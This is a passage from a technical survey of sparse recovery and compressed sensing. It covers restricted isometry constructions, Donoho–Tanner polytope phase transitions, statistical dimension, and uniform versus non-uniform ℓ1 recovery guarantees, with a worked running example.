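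The full frame is a poor restricted isometry because its graph contains lines of p mutually adjacent vertices. The Gram matrix of the atoms on such a line has the eigenvalue p/(p² + 1). For p = 11, the sum of the 11 atoms on a line has only 9% of the squared length it would have if they were orthogonal. Since p is about m^(1/3), the frame fails at a sparsity well below √m, so the construction has to leave out enough vertices to break up these lines.

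### Selecting vertices with a theorem about spheres

A vertex (x, y, z, r) also describes a sphere with center (x, y, z) and signed radius r, and adjacent vertices represent spheres that touch. In *Sphere tangencies, line incidences, and Lie's line-sphere correspondence*, Zahl (2020) studied how many pairs among s spheres can touch. Sophus Lie's correspondence turns each sphere into a line in a three-dimensional space over a larger field, and two spheres touch exactly when their lines are coplanar. This let Zahl use strong recent theorems about intersecting lines.

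Zahl's theorem applies to collections of s spheres, where s is at most p². It bounds the number of lines of mutually adjacent vertices that contain at least two members of the collection by a constant times s^(3/2), unless the collection has at least √s members on each of two complementary conics. Complementary conics are two plane curves of degree two such that every vertex on one is adjacent to every vertex on the other. For example, the circle of points (x, y, 0, 0) with x² + y² = 1 is complementary to the hyperbola of points (0, 0, z, r) with r² − z² = 1.

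The condition on p ensures that −1 is not a square modulo p, as the theorem requires. If −1 were a square, spheres would contain lines. Many spheres of equal radius could then share one line, and pairing their centers with points on that line would produce far too many adjacent pairs.

It remains to choose vertices that never crowd onto a line or a conic. Kümmerle and Mixon keep those of the form

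(x, y, z, N(x, y, z) + t),

where t runs over L fixed values. N is a particular cubic polynomial, the norm from the field with p³ elements to the field with p elements. Along every line in (x, y, z)-space it remains truly cubic. For a single value of t, the selected vertices therefore meet any line in at most 3 points. They meet any conic in at most 6, by Bézout's theorem on the intersections of curves.

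For any two values of t, at most 12 of their combined vertices lie on any one conic. In a set of s > 144 of these vertices, no conic can therefore contain √s points, so Zahl's exception cannot occur. Each line contains at most 6 of the points and contributes at most 15 edges, so the set has at most a constant times s^(3/2) edges. Summing over all pairs of values gives at most order L s^(3/2) edges among any s selected vertices, for s up to p², which is the density the norm estimate requires.

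The selected dictionary has n = Lp³ atoms in m ≈ p³ dimensions. If L = log p and k = p²/(log p)⁶, rounded down, the restricted isometry constant δ_k tends to zero as p grows. This proves restricted isometry for k = m^(2/3 − o(1)), with n/m growing slowly.

The coherence of this matrix is about m^(−1/3), well above the Welch bound, so row sums alone would guarantee restricted isometry only for up to order m^(1/3) active atoms. Restricted isometry at k near m^(2/3) therefore does not require low coherence. The Steiner frames show that low coherence is also not sufficient for restricted isometry beyond √m.

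As with the earlier constructions, the gain appears only at very large sizes. For p = 11, reaching 10,000 atoms takes L = 8, but a line has only 11 points, so a limit of 24 points per line excludes nothing. For p ≥ 7, the value of k chosen in the proof stays below √m until m reaches about 10⁶⁰. The choice of k leaves some slack in the logarithms, but the constant in Zahl's theorem is unspecified, so the result gives no guarantee for the running example.

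### How the proof was found and checked

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the main theorem in a single attempt. Kümmerle and Mixon then worked out why the proof works. In long conversations with ChatGPT, they isolated the estimate that combines row sums with flat sums, identified the limit at 2/3, and explored subsets of two-distance tight frames in general. ChatGPT also wrote a first draft of the paper, which they completely rewrote.

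They report that every theorem, lemma and proposition in the paper has a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The formal proofs also cover the case of Zahl's theorem used here and the theorem of Guth and Zahl that it depends on. AI agents wrote the proofs, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 directing two OpenAI models. The published arguments behind Zahl's theorem needed some local corrections, none of which changed its statement. The formal proofs do not cover the claim that an algorithm can build the matrix in polynomial time.

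### Why the method and the matrix stop at 2/3

Kümmerle and Mixon prove that m^(2/3) is the limit for proofs that use only the absolute values of inner products. Specialists had long taken the limit to be √m. Holger Rauhut wrote that Gershgorin's bound "seems to be the optimal estimate" using only these values.

For each group of k atoms, take the Gram matrix minus the identity and replace every entry by its absolute value. Let Δ_k be the largest spectral norm among these matrices. Taking absolute values never lowers the norm, so δ_k ≤ Δ_k. The row-sum estimate and the new one are both upper bounds on Δ_k as well as δ_k, so neither can be smaller than a lower bound on Δ_k.

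Consider the inner products of one atom with the n − 1 others. The squares of the k − 1 largest add up to at most Δ_k², because these entries form a column of one of the matrices. The rest are therefore at most Δ_k/√(k − 1) in absolute value. Averaging over all groups of k atoms also shows that the mean absolute inner product in the whole dictionary is at most Δ_k/(k − 1). Hence the squared inner products of an atom with the others add up, on average over the atoms, to at most

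Δ_k² + (n − 1) · Δ_k/√(k − 1) · Δ_k/(k − 1).

The argument behind the Welch bound shows that the same average is at least n/m − 1. Comparing the two gives

Δ_k² ≥ (n/m − 1)/(1 + (n − 1)/(k − 1)^(3/2)).

If Δ_k tends to zero while n/m grows without limit, k must grow more slowly than m^(2/3).

In the running example, this inequality allows Δ_2k < 1 only for k up to 58 and the Cai–Zhang condition only for k up to 35. For row sums, the limits are 17 and 12. These are upper limits on what absolute values could certify, and the theorem does not supply a dictionary that attains them.

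Accounting for the signs would not improve the result for this matrix. If an atom has inner products of size μ with k − 1 others, its column in the Gram matrix minus the identity has length at least μ√(k − 1), whatever the signs, so δ_k is at least μ√(k − 1). Such an atom must exist for the relevant k. Subtracting the smaller inner product from every entry of the full Gram matrix leaves a matrix of rank at most m + 1 with n diagonal entries close to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared entries of this matrix sum to at least about n²/m. When n is much larger than m, the diagonal contributes only a small part of this sum, and the pairs with large inner products must contribute the rest. Some atom therefore has many more than 1/μ² large inner products. Since μ is about m^(−1/3), δ_k reaches 1 at about k = m^(2/3).

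A proof of uniqueness beyond that point could not rely on restricted isometry with the usual scaling. Sparse codes may still be unique there, because δ_k can also reach 1 when the dictionary stretches some vectors too much.

Kümmerle and Mixon leave open the problem of finding an explicit matrix with an exponent above 2/3. They suggest keeping row sums for the small inner products and applying the cancellation methods of Bourgain and colleagues to the large ones.

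## Donoho–Tanner phase transitions and projected polytopes

In a Gaussian dictionary with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 atoms, restricted isometry guarantees ℓ1 recovery for at most 3 active atoms. Analyzing projected polytopes raises this limit to about 49 for every code at once, and to about 189 for nearly every code. The improvement comes from the fact that ℓ1 minimization recovers a code if and only if a certain face of a polytope is still a face after projection.

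### Recovery and surviving faces

The codes whose absolute coefficients sum to at most 1 form a polytope in n dimensions, the cross-polytope C. For n = 2 it is a square standing on one corner, and for n = 3 it is an octahedron. Its 2n vertices are the codes whose only nonzero coefficient is 1 or −1. Any k vertices that include no opposite pair span a face of dimension k − 1. Each choice of k active atoms and their signs gives one such face, so C has 2^k times (n choose k) faces of dimension k − 1.

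Multiplying by D projects C onto an m-dimensional polytope P, the convex hull of the atoms and their negatives. Some faces of C become faces of P, while others pass through its interior.

A code x with k active atoms, scaled so that its absolute coefficients sum to 1, lies inside the face F of C that has the same support and signs. Donoho proved that ℓ1 minimization returns x if and only if the image DF is a (k − 1)-dimensional face of P. The proof below assumes that the atoms are in general position, which holds for Gaussian atoms with probability one.

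If DF is a face of P, some vector w, called a dual certificate, has inner product 1 with every point of DF and less than 1 with every other point of P. Let x′ be any code for the signal y = Dx. Every atom's inner product with w is at most 1 in absolute value, so ⟨w, y⟩ is at most the ℓ1 norm of x′. Since ⟨w, y⟩ = 1, which is the ℓ1 norm of x, no code has a smaller norm than x. A code x′ with the same norm can use only the vertices of DF, and those k vectors are linearly independent, so x′ = x.

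If DF is not a face, then y lies in the interior of P. For small enough ε > 0, (1 + ε)y also lies in P and therefore has a code with absolute sum at most 1. Dividing that code by 1 + ε gives a code for y with a smaller absolute sum than x, so ℓ1 minimization does not return x.

For a given dictionary, ℓ1 minimization recovers either every code with a given support and signs or none of them, regardless of the sizes of the coefficients. In *Precise Undersampling Theorems*, Donoho and Tanner express the share of codes recovered as the number of (k − 1)-dimensional faces of P divided by the number of such faces of C, with every support and sign pattern counted equally.

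### An octahedron in the plane

The color dictionary, with three atoms in two dimensions, projects an octahedron to the plane. The atoms point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and their negatives at 180, 300 and 60 degrees, so the projection P is a regular hexagon. This is the outline of an octahedron viewed directly facing one of its triangular faces.

All six vertices of the octahedron become corners of the hexagon, so ℓ1 minimization recovers every code with one active atom. Only six of the octahedron's twelve edges become sides of the hexagon. Each side joins an atom to the negative of a different atom, so ℓ1 minimization recovers codes with two active atoms of opposite sign, such as red minus green. The edge from red to green cuts across the inside of the hexagon. Red plus green is the same point as minus blue, whose code has an absolute sum of 1 instead of 2, so ℓ1 minimization returns minus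 blue.

### Neighborliness and the two thresholds

A polytope that is symmetric about the origin is centrally k-neighborly if every set of k vertices containing no opposite pair spans a (k − 1)-dimensional face. When the projected polytope P keeps all 2n vertices, central k-neighborliness means that ℓ1 minimization recovers every code with at most k active atoms.

High-dimensional polytopes can be far more neighborly than low-dimensional ones, but central symmetry limits how neighborly they can be. Donoho (2006), in *High-Dimensional Centrally Symmetric Polytopes with Neighborliness Proportional to Dimension*, cites McMullen and Shephard's upper bound of (m + 1)/3 on neighborliness. In the running example, this means that no dictionary lets ℓ1 minimization recover all codes with k active atoms when k is above 333, although a full-spark dictionary makes every code with up to 500 active atoms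 unique. For large n/m, Linial and Novik proved a tighter upper bound, with k at most of order m/log(n/m).

Asking for most faces to survive is a weaker requirement than asking for all of them. Let m, n and k grow with m/n and k/m fixed. For a Gaussian dictionary, each value of m/n has two critical values of k/m:

- Below the strong threshold, all faces of dimension k − 1 survive with probability approaching one, so ℓ1 minimization recovers every code.
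- Below the weak threshold, the fraction of faces that survive approaches one, so ℓ1 minimization recovers nearly every code.

Donoho and Tanner, in *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization*, computed both.

| m/n | Strong threshold for k/m | Weak threshold for k/m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.049 | 0.188 |
| 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.266 |
| 0.50 | 0.089 | 0.385 |
| 0.75 | 0.117 | 0.533 |
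| 0.90 | 0.140 | 0.677 |

With m = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the values in the first row correspond to 48.8 and 188.3 active atoms. For n = 2m, the weak threshold is about 19 percent of the n coefficients, which fits the 17 percent that Candes and Tao reached in their experiments.

The weak threshold passes 1/2 when m/n is about 0.70. Above that ratio, ℓ1 minimization recovers most codes even at sparsities where some codes are not unique.

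Donoho also defined a sectional threshold between the strong and weak ones. Below it, for all but a small fraction of supports, the projection preserves the face for every sign pattern on the support. As m/n approaches 1, his computed values for the strong, sectional and weak thresholds approach 0.168, 0.352 and 1.

### Counting faces with angles

Affentranger and Schneider found an exact formula for the expected number of faces after a random projection. Applied to the cross-polytope, it gives the expected number of (k − 1)-dimensional faces that disappear:

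2 Σ_{s≥0} Σ_F Σ_G β(F, G) γ(G, C).

Here F runs over the faces of C of dimension k − 1, and G runs over the faces of dimension m + 1 + 2s that contain F, counting C as a face of itself. The internal angle β(F, G) is the probability that a random direction within the space G spans, starting from a point inside F, leads into G. The external angle γ(G, C) is the probability that, for a random direction perpendicular to G, all of C lies on or behind the hyperplane through G with that direction as its normal.

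For an octahedron projected to a random plane, the formula has only one term for each edge F, with G = C. The external angle is 1. The internal angle is the angle between the two triangles that meet at the edge, 109.5 degrees, or 0.304 of a full turn. An edge disappears if a line through one of its points, parallel to the direction of projection, enters the interior of the octahedron. The formula has a factor of 2 because the line can enter in either of two directions. Each edge therefore disappears with probability 0.608, so on average 7.3 of the twelve edges disappear and 4.7 remain. Every such outline is a quadrilateral or a hexagon, so about 35 percent of random projections give a hexagon.

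In high dimensions the sum has a vast number of terms, but the symmetry of the cross-polytope makes them manageable. All its proper faces are simplices, and the angles depend only on the dimensions of F and G. Böröczky and Henk gave the external angle of an ℓ-dimensional face as an integral:

√((ℓ + 1)/π) ∫₀^∞ exp(−(ℓ + 1)t²) erf(t)^(n−ℓ−1) dt.

The formula follows from the shape of the outward normals. Each has entries of absolute value t on the ℓ + 1 coordinates that the face uses, and entries between −t and t elsewhere. The exponential is the Gaussian weight of the ℓ + 1 entries, and each factor erf(t) is the probability that one of the other n − ℓ − 1 entries lies between −t and t.

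Donoho let all the dimensions grow together and computed the exponential rate of each factor. The number of pairs (F, G) grows exponentially in n, while both angles shrink exponentially. If their product shrinks faster than the number of pairs grows for every possible dimension of G, the expected number of lost faces tends to zero. The largest k/m for which this holds is his strong threshold. The weak threshold allows the expected number of lost faces to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the total number of faces.

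The strong threshold obtained this way is only a lower bound on the true limit. The expected number of lost faces bounds the probability of losing any, but a few unusual dictionaries that lose enormous numbers of faces can make the expectation large even when that probability is small. In *Various thresholds for ℓ1-optimization in compressed sensing* (2009), Stojnic instead used a theorem of Gordon to bound the probability that the null space of D contains a unit vector with at least half of its absolute sum on k entries. His bound is higher than Donoho's for some ratios m/n, but lower at m = 1,000 and n = 10,000, where it is about 34 active atoms. *Lifting ℓ1-optimization strong and sectional thresholds* (2013) refines the method.

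### Few dimensions and many atoms

For small m/n the thresholds have simple limits. Donoho and Tanner (2006), in *Counting Faces of Randomly-Projected Polytopes When the Projection Radically Lowers Dimension*, proved that ℓ1 minimization recovers nearly all codes once m exceeds about

2k log(n/m),

and all codes once m exceeds about

2e k log(n/(m√π)).

The factor √π matters less as n/m grows, so recovering every code eventually takes about e ≈ 2.7 times as many dimensions as recovering nearly every code. These laws hold even when n grows much faster than m, as long as log n stays small compared with m. For comparison, the sharpest restricted isometry condition for Gaussian matrices requires about 23.2 k log n dimensions.

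The laws are still rough at n/m = 10. For nearly all codes, they give 217 active atoms, compared with the computed 188. For all codes, the strong law converges slowly and gives 106, compared with the computed 49.

### Guarantees at a finite size

The thresholds hold in the limit of large dictionaries. In *Exponential Bounds Implying Construction of Compressed Sensing Matrices*, Donoho and Tanner (2008) turned them into guarantees for specific sizes, including m = 1,000 and n = 10,000. With probability at least one half, a single Gaussian draw of this size lets ℓ1 minimization recover every code with up to 45 active atoms. A simplified form of their bound, which rests partly on numerical evaluation, puts the probability of failure below 1 percent if the limit is 44 active atoms.

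The proof allows k = 45 because the bound on the expected number of lost faces falls exponentially in mθ, where θ is the fractional distance below the strong threshold. The sum over faces contributes a factor of about n⁵, but the exponential decay outweighs it even at θ = 0.08. Donoho and Tanner calculated that an argument of Rudelson and Vershynin, who had not optimized its constants, certifies only 3 active atoms with 1,089 dimensions.

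For codes with 86 active atoms, the same paper guarantees an expected failure rate of at most 10⁻¹⁵. There are about 10²³⁹ patterns of support and sign at this sparsity, so the guarantee still allows about 10²²⁴ of them to fail. A randomly chosen code would almost never have one of these failing patterns, but an adversary who can inspect the dictionary might look for one.

### Statistical dimension

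Donoho's calculation shows that a noticeable share of codes fail above the weak threshold. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) proved in *Living on the edge* that nearly all of them fail. Their proof also covers many other convex methods and gives the width of the transition.

They start from the descent cone K of a code x, which contains every direction z such that a small enough step from x along z does not increase the absolute sum. ℓ1 minimization returns x exactly when no nonzero direction in K satisfies Dz = 0. For a Gaussian dictionary, the solutions of Dz = 0 form a uniformly random subspace of dimension n − m. If K were itself a subspace, the two would almost surely meet only at zero when the dimension of K was at most m. Amelunxen and colleagues showed that a cone behaves in nearly the same way, with its statistical dimension in place of the ordinary one:

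sdim(K) = E‖Π_K(g)‖².

Here g is a vector of n independent standard Gaussians and Π_K(g) is the point of K nearest to g. The statistical dimension of a subspace is its usual dimension. For the cone of nonnegative vectors it is n/2, because the projection keeps the positive entries of g and sets the rest to zero.

The intrinsic volumes of the cone K provide the connection with polytope angles. The intrinsic volume v_j is the probability that Π_K(g) lies inside a face of K of dimension j. The probabilities v_0, …, v_n add up to 1, and the mean dimension is sdim(K). A random null space meets K away from zero with probability 2(v_{m+1} + v_{m+3} + …), the same sum that the angle formula gives for a single face of the cross-polytope. For an edge of the octahedron, v_1, v_2 and v_3 are 0.196, 0.5 and 0.304. The mean dimension is therefore 2.11, slightly above the two dimensions of the plane, which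 agrees with a survival rate slightly below one half.

Amelunxen and colleagues proved that the intrinsic volumes of every convex cone concentrate around their mean. If m exceeds sdim(K) by λ, ℓ1 minimization fails with probability at most

4 exp(−λ²/(8(ω² + λ))),

where ω² is the smaller of sdim(K) and n − sdim(K). If m falls short of sdim(K) by λ, the same expression bounds the probability of success.

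### The formula and its solution for the running example

To compute sdim(K), Amelunxen and colleagues use the polar cone, the set of vectors whose inner product with every vector in K is at most zero. The squared length of Π_K(g) equals the squared distance from g to the polar cone. For the descent cone of a k-sparse code x, each vector in the polar cone has some τ ≥ 0 such that its entries equal τ times the sign of x on the support and lie between −τ and τ elsewhere.

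For a fixed τ, each active coordinate contributes 1 + τ² to the expected squared distance. An inactive coordinate contributes only if its Gaussian entry exceeds τ in absolute value. Choosing the best single τ gives

sdim(K) ≈ min over τ of k(1 + τ²) + (n − k) E[(|g₁| − τ)₊²],

where (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero. The right side is never too small, because the exact expression may choose a different τ for each g. It exceeds the true value by at most 2√(n/k).

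In the running example, the right side reaches 1,000 at k ≈ 189.4, with τ ≈ 1.735. At k = 189, the active coordinates contribute about 758 dimensions and the 9,811 inactive ones about 240. One more active atom adds about four dimensions to the total. The possible error of 2√(n/k) is less than 15 dimensions, so the crossover lies between 189 and about 193 active atoms. Donoho and Tanner's earlier figure of 188.3 comes from evaluating the angles numerically, and the two methods give the same curve in the large-size limit.

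The formula also explains the law for small m/n, where the dictionary has very many atoms per dimension. The best τ is then near √(2 log(n/m)), and the inactive coordinates contribute relatively little. Each active atom therefore accounts for about τ² dimensions, which gives m ≈ 2k log(n/m).

### Width of the transition

The bound on the probability of failure goes from uninformative to strong over a range of order ω, which is about 32 dimensions, or 8 active atoms, in the running example. With its explicit constants, the theorem guarantees that the probability of recovery is at least 99 percent for up to 136 active atoms and at most 1 percent for 265 or more.

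The actual transition is narrower. *From Steiner Formulas for Cones to Concentration of Intrinsic Volumes* (2013) shows that ‖Π_K(g)‖² has a chi-square distribution with a random number of degrees of freedom, equal to k with probability v_k, the kth intrinsic volume. The variance of the intrinsic volumes is therefore the variance of ‖Π_K(g)‖² minus 2 sdim(K). In the running example, this gives a standard deviation of about 31 dimensions. *Gaussian Phase Transitions and Conic Intrinsic Volumes* (2014) proves that the intrinsic volumes of many high-dimensional cones approach a normal distribution. Under that approximation, the probability of recovery falls from 99 percent at about 170 active atoms to 1 percent at about 210.

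| Gaussian dictionary with m = 1,000 and n = 10,000 | Active atoms |
|---|---|
| Recovery of every code, guaranteed with probability at least 1/2 | 45 |
| Strong threshold from angles | 49 |
| Recovery of a given code with probability at least 99%, guaranteed | 136 |
| Weak threshold from the statistical dimension | 189 |
| Recovery of a given code with probability at most 1%, guaranteed | 265 |

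The theorems concern Gaussian atoms that have not been scaled to unit length. In 1,000 dimensions their lengths vary by only about 2 percent, so scaling should change these figures very little.

Experiments agree closely with the weak threshold. Amelunxen and colleagues used 100 atoms and ran 50 trials for every combination of m and k, with random supports and coefficients of ±1. The contour where half the trials succeeded matched the formula almost exactly. Donoho and Tanner tested dictionaries of 10,000 atoms in only 10 to 100 dimensions, and the computed threshold again tracked the change from success to failure. These results don't establish whether the same curve describes non-Gaussian dictionaries.

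Nobody can test the strong threshold this way, because it concerns every code at once and a random search would almost never find a rare bad one. In 2013, Amelunxen and colleagues described the existence and exact location of a sharp strong transition for k proportional to n as an open problem. Stojnic's null-space approach also gives the failure side of the weak threshold, as shown in *Upper-bounding ℓ1-optimization weak thresholds* (2013).

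### Nonnegative codes

If we know that all coefficients are nonnegative, we can restrict ℓ1 minimization to nonnegative codes, for which the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the coefficients. The simplex then replaces the cross-polytope. Its vertices are the n codes with one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest 0, and its projection is the convex hull of the atoms without their negatives.

In the color example this hull is a triangle, and all three edges of the original simplex remain as its sides. After rescaling, red plus green lies on one of these sides. Minus blue is no longer an allowed code, so the method now returns red plus green.

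The same argument with w works in general if the hull contains the origin in its interior, which is almost certain for 10,000 Gaussian atoms in 1,000 dimensions. The thresholds are higher for nonnegative codes than for codes that can mix signs. At m/n = 0.5, for example, the weak threshold is 0.558 instead of 0.385. For nonnegative codes at m/n = 0.1, Donoho and Tanner computed a strong threshold of 0.060 and a weak threshold of 0.241, or about 60 and 241 active atoms in the running example.

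In the formula for the statistical dimension, only the contribution of the inactive coordinates changes. Inactive entries in the polar cone can now be arbitrarily negative, so an inactive coordinate contributes only when its Gaussian entry exceeds τ, and no longer when it falls below −τ. This halves the inactive coordinates' contribution for any given τ. Solving the new formula gives 241 active atoms, which agrees with the angle calculation.

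The advantage of restricting codes to nonnegative values fades as m/n shrinks. In this limit, the m required for nearly all codes is about 2k log(n/m), with or without the restriction. The m required for all nonnegative codes is about 2e k log(n/(2m√π)), and allowing either sign only removes the factor 2 inside the logarithm.

Knowing that the coefficients are nonnegative does not by itself remove the need for minimization. If the origin lies inside the hull, some combination of atoms with positive coefficients equals zero, and adding those coefficients to any nonnegative code gives another nonnegative code for the same signal, with a larger sum. Tanner's *Phase Transitions of the Regular Polytopes and Cone* relates uniqueness without minimization to another shape, the orthant of nonnegative vectors. The orthant's weak threshold is 2 − n/m, which drops to zero once n reaches 2m.

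For nonnegative codes, a designed dictionary can handle many more active atoms than a Gaussian one. Points on the moment curve (t, t², …, t^m) form a polytope in which every set of up to m/2 vertices spans a face, however many points are used. A related dictionary built from the lowest Fourier frequencies lets the method recover every nonnegative code if m ≥ 2k + 1. With 1,000 dimensions, that covers 499 active atoms, compared with about 60 for a Gaussian dictionary. No such construction exists for codes whose entries can have either sign when n/m is large, because central neighborliness can be at most of order m/log(n/m).

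### Codes above the weak threshold

Above the weak threshold, ℓ1 minimization fails for nearly every code, but usually no other code for the same signal is as sparse. In the running example, full spark still makes every code with 300 active atoms unique. ℓ1 minimization returns a different code because its coefficients have a smaller sum of absolute values.

That other code is almost always much less sparse. When a code's face passes through the interior of P, scaling a typical signal on that face up to the surface of P gives a point inside a face of the highest dimension, m − 1. Such a face has m vertices, so the method returns a code with m = 1,000 active atoms instead of the original 300.

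Other methods can get past this limit. The iterative method of Lai, Li and Mondo recovered codes with more than 32 active atoms in dictionaries whose weak threshold is about 25.

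## Guarantees for every code and guarantees for one given code

For a Gaussian dictionary, the strong threshold concerns all codes at once and the weak threshold concerns nearly all of them. The same distinction applies to any random dictionary and any recovery method. Ayaz and Rauhut (2010), in *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices*, define two kinds of guarantee, which differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

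- **Uniform:** with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of D, every k-sparse code is recovered.
- **Non-uniform:** for every k-sparse code x, with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of D, x is recovered.

A uniform guarantee implies the non-uniform one. The converse fails because the dictionaries that are bad for one code may differ from those that are bad for another.

### When each code is safe but no dictionary is

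Suppose we pick one of 100 dictionaries at random to represent 100 codes, and dictionary number i fails only on code number i. Each code then has a 99 percent chance of recovery, but no dictionary recovers all 100 codes.

At some sizes, a Gaussian dictionary is very likely to allow recovery of any one given code but never allows recovery of every code. With 9,000 dimensions, 10,000 atoms and codes with 5,000 active atoms, the statistical dimension of the descent cone is about 8,313. By the bound of Amelunxen and colleagues, the probability that ℓ1 minimization fails on any one given code is then below 10⁻¹⁰. But 5,000 is more than half the number of dimensions, so every dictionary of this size has pairs of such codes that produce the same signal, and the probability of recovering every code is zero.

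### The price of a union bound

Because the success of ℓ1 minimization depends only on a code's support and signs, a union bound over all k-sparse codes needs just one term for each such pattern, or at most (2en/k)^k terms. If ℓ1 minimization fails on each pattern with probability at most ε, it fails on at least one with probability at most (2en/k)^k ε. A non-uniform guarantee therefore becomes a uniform one if ε is well below

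exp(−k log(2en/k)).

*Analyzing Weighted ℓ1 Minimization for Sparse Recovery with Nonuniform Sparse Models* (2010) describes strong thresholds as the result of this kind of union bound.

In the running example of 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 atoms, the bound of Amelunxen and colleagues guarantees recovery of a given code with 99 percent probability for up to 136 active atoms. Multiplying the bound on the failure probability by the number of patterns gives a guarantee for every code, but only up to 11 active atoms. Part of this drop comes from loose constants, since Donoho and Tanner's sharper estimates cover every code up to 45 active atoms.

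### A certificate for one code

Proofs for a single code usually construct a dual certificate, the vector w that appeared earlier as the normal to a face of the projected polytope. Let S be the support of x, and let d_j be atom number j. If the atoms in S are linearly independent and some w satisfies

⟨w, d_i⟩ = sign(x_i) for i in S, and |⟨w, d_j⟩| < 1 for all other j,

then x is the unique code that ℓ1 minimization returns. Ayaz and Rauhut credit this theorem to Jean-Jacques Fuchs for real numbers and to Joel Tropp for complex ones.

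The argument with polytope faces already used such a w to show this. A direct calculation also bounds how much larger the norm of any other code x + h for the same signal is. On the support, |x_i + h_i| is at least sign(x_i)(x_i + h_i), so

‖x + h‖₁ ≥ ‖x‖₁ + Σ_{i∈S} sign(x_i)h_i + Σ_{j∉S} |h_j|.

Because Dh = 0, the inner product of w with Dh is zero, so the first sum equals −Σ_{j∉S} ⟨w, d_j⟩h_j. Hence

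‖x + h‖₁ ≥ ‖x‖₁ + Σ_{j∉S} (1 − |⟨w, d_j⟩|)|h_j|.

The right side exceeds ‖x‖₁ unless h is zero outside S, and then the independence of the atoms in S forces h = 0.

In the color dictionary, the code red minus green has the certificate w = (1, −1/√3), whose inner products with red, green and blue are 1, −1 and 0. For red plus green, the only solution to the two equations on the support is w = (1, √3). Its inner product with blue is −2, which exceeds 1 in absolute value, so no certificate exists. This agrees with the earlier finding that ℓ1 minimization returns minus blue instead.

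### The Gaussian calculation

When k is less than m, many vectors satisfy the equations on the support. Fuchs chose the shortest one, which is the least-squares solution

w = D_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s,

where D_S contains the active atoms and s their signs. Candès and Recht (2011), in *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models*, use it to obtain an explicit guarantee for Gaussian dictionaries.

The vector w depends only on the active atoms, which are independent of the inactive ones. So if the entries of D have variance 1/m, then once the active atoms are fixed, the inner product of w with each inactive atom is Gaussian with mean zero and variance ‖w‖²/m.

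It remains to find the length of w. We have ‖w‖² = sᵀ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s, and the Gaussian distribution looks the same in every direction, so we can replace s by a vector of the same length √k along the first coordinate. Then ‖w‖² is k times the first diagonal entry of (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹. That entry is 1 divided by the squared distance from the first active atom to the span of the others. The squared distance is a sum of m − k + 1 squared Gaussians, each with variance 1/m, so it is close to (m − k)/m. Each inactive atom's inner product with w therefore has a standard deviation of about

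√(k/(m − k)).

The largest of about n Gaussian numbers is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations from zero. Its magnitude stays below 1 if m exceeds about 2k log n + k.

Candès and Recht's theorem makes this precise. For any β > 1, if m ≥ 2βk log n + k, then ℓ1 minimization recovers a given k-sparse code with probability at least 1 − 2n^(−f), where

f = (√(β/(2k) + β − 1) − √(β/(2k)))².

With β = 2, the running example allows k = 26, and the probability of failure is below 0.4 percent. Ayaz and Rauhut instead bound the length of w using the smallest singular value of D_S and get the same leading term, 2k log n.

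Both papers also cover entries of ±1/√m with random signs, again with the constant 2 in the limit. For these entries, however, Ayaz and Rauhut's explicit condition for a failure probability of 1 percent applies only when n is above about 10⁷⁴.

The constant 2 matches Donoho and Tanner's law for nearly all codes, but their law uses log(n/m), which is 2.3 here, instead of log n, which is 9.2. The results differ because the one with log n relies on one particular certificate, the least-squares certificate. Evaluating the Gaussian tails directly shows that this certificate works in half of all draws at about 59 active atoms. Some other certificate usually exists up to about 189 active atoms.

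The least-squares certificate does much worse when it has to work for every code. An adversary can choose an inactive atom, activate the k atoms that overlap with it most, and match their signs to those overlaps. Each overlap is about √(2 log(n/k)/m), and they add up, so the inner product of w with the chosen atom reaches 1 once m falls to about 2k² log(n/k), which is the square-root barrier again. In the running example, the ten atoms that overlap most with a given atom have inner products with it that average about 0.11, so the certificate fails for some codes with about 10 active atoms.

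| Gaussian dictionary with m = 1,000 and n = 10,000 | One code fixed in advance | Every code at once |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares certificate, guaranteed | 26 | 5 |
| Least-squares certificate, estimated limit | about 59 | about 10 |
| ℓ1 minimization, computed threshold | 189 | 49 |

The 5 in the first row comes from multiplying Candès and Recht's failure bound by the number of patterns, which gives a failure probability below 0.2.

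### Recovery without restricted isometry

The calculation above requires independent atoms. When D consists of random rows of a Fourier or Hadamard matrix, the same choice of rows determines both the active and inactive atoms, so w is no longer independent of the inactive ones. *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing* (Candès and Plan, 2010) proves a non-uniform guarantee that covers this case, and the proof does not need the restricted isometry property (RIP).

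They draw the rows of D independently from one distribution and divide them by √m. Before this scaling, the entries of a row must be uncorrelated with mean square 1, and no squared entry may exceed a bound B. If

m ≥ C(1 + β)Bk log n

for a certain constant C, then ℓ1 minimization recovers a given k-sparse code with probability at least 1 − 5/n − e^(−β). Fourier rows, Hadamard rows and rows of random signs all have B = 1. At the other extreme, a row may reveal a single randomly chosen coefficient, scaled by √n. Then B = n, and even a code with one active atom takes about n log n rows, because the sample has to hit that one coefficient. Candès and Plan also show that the order Bk log n cannot be improved for all such distributions.

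*Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling* (Candès and Romberg, 2006) had already reached the same order for rows of orthogonal matrices, but only for codes with random signs. Candès and Plan allow any support and any signs, as long as the code is fixed before the rows are drawn. *RIPless compressed sensing from anisotropic measurements* (2012) extends the theory to rows whose entries are correlated or have unequal variances.

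When the rows of a matrix are sampled at random, a guarantee for every code can require more rows than a guarantee for one given code, by more than a constant factor. The lower bound of Błasiok and colleagues for the Walsh matrix shows this.

### The golfing construction

The proof uses a method that Gross invented in *Recovering Low-Rank Matrices From Few Coefficients In Any Basis* (2009) for the related problem of recovering a low-rank matrix from a few of its coefficients. Earlier proofs took dozens of pages to construct an exact certificate by inverting a random matrix. Gross showed that an approximate certificate is enough and built one in steps.

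In Candès and Plan's version for sparse codes, let v = Dᵀw be the vector of inner products of w with all the atoms. An exact certificate has v equal to s on the support. The approximate one only has to satisfy

‖v_S − s‖ ≤ 1/4, and |v_j| ≤ 1/4 for all j outside S.

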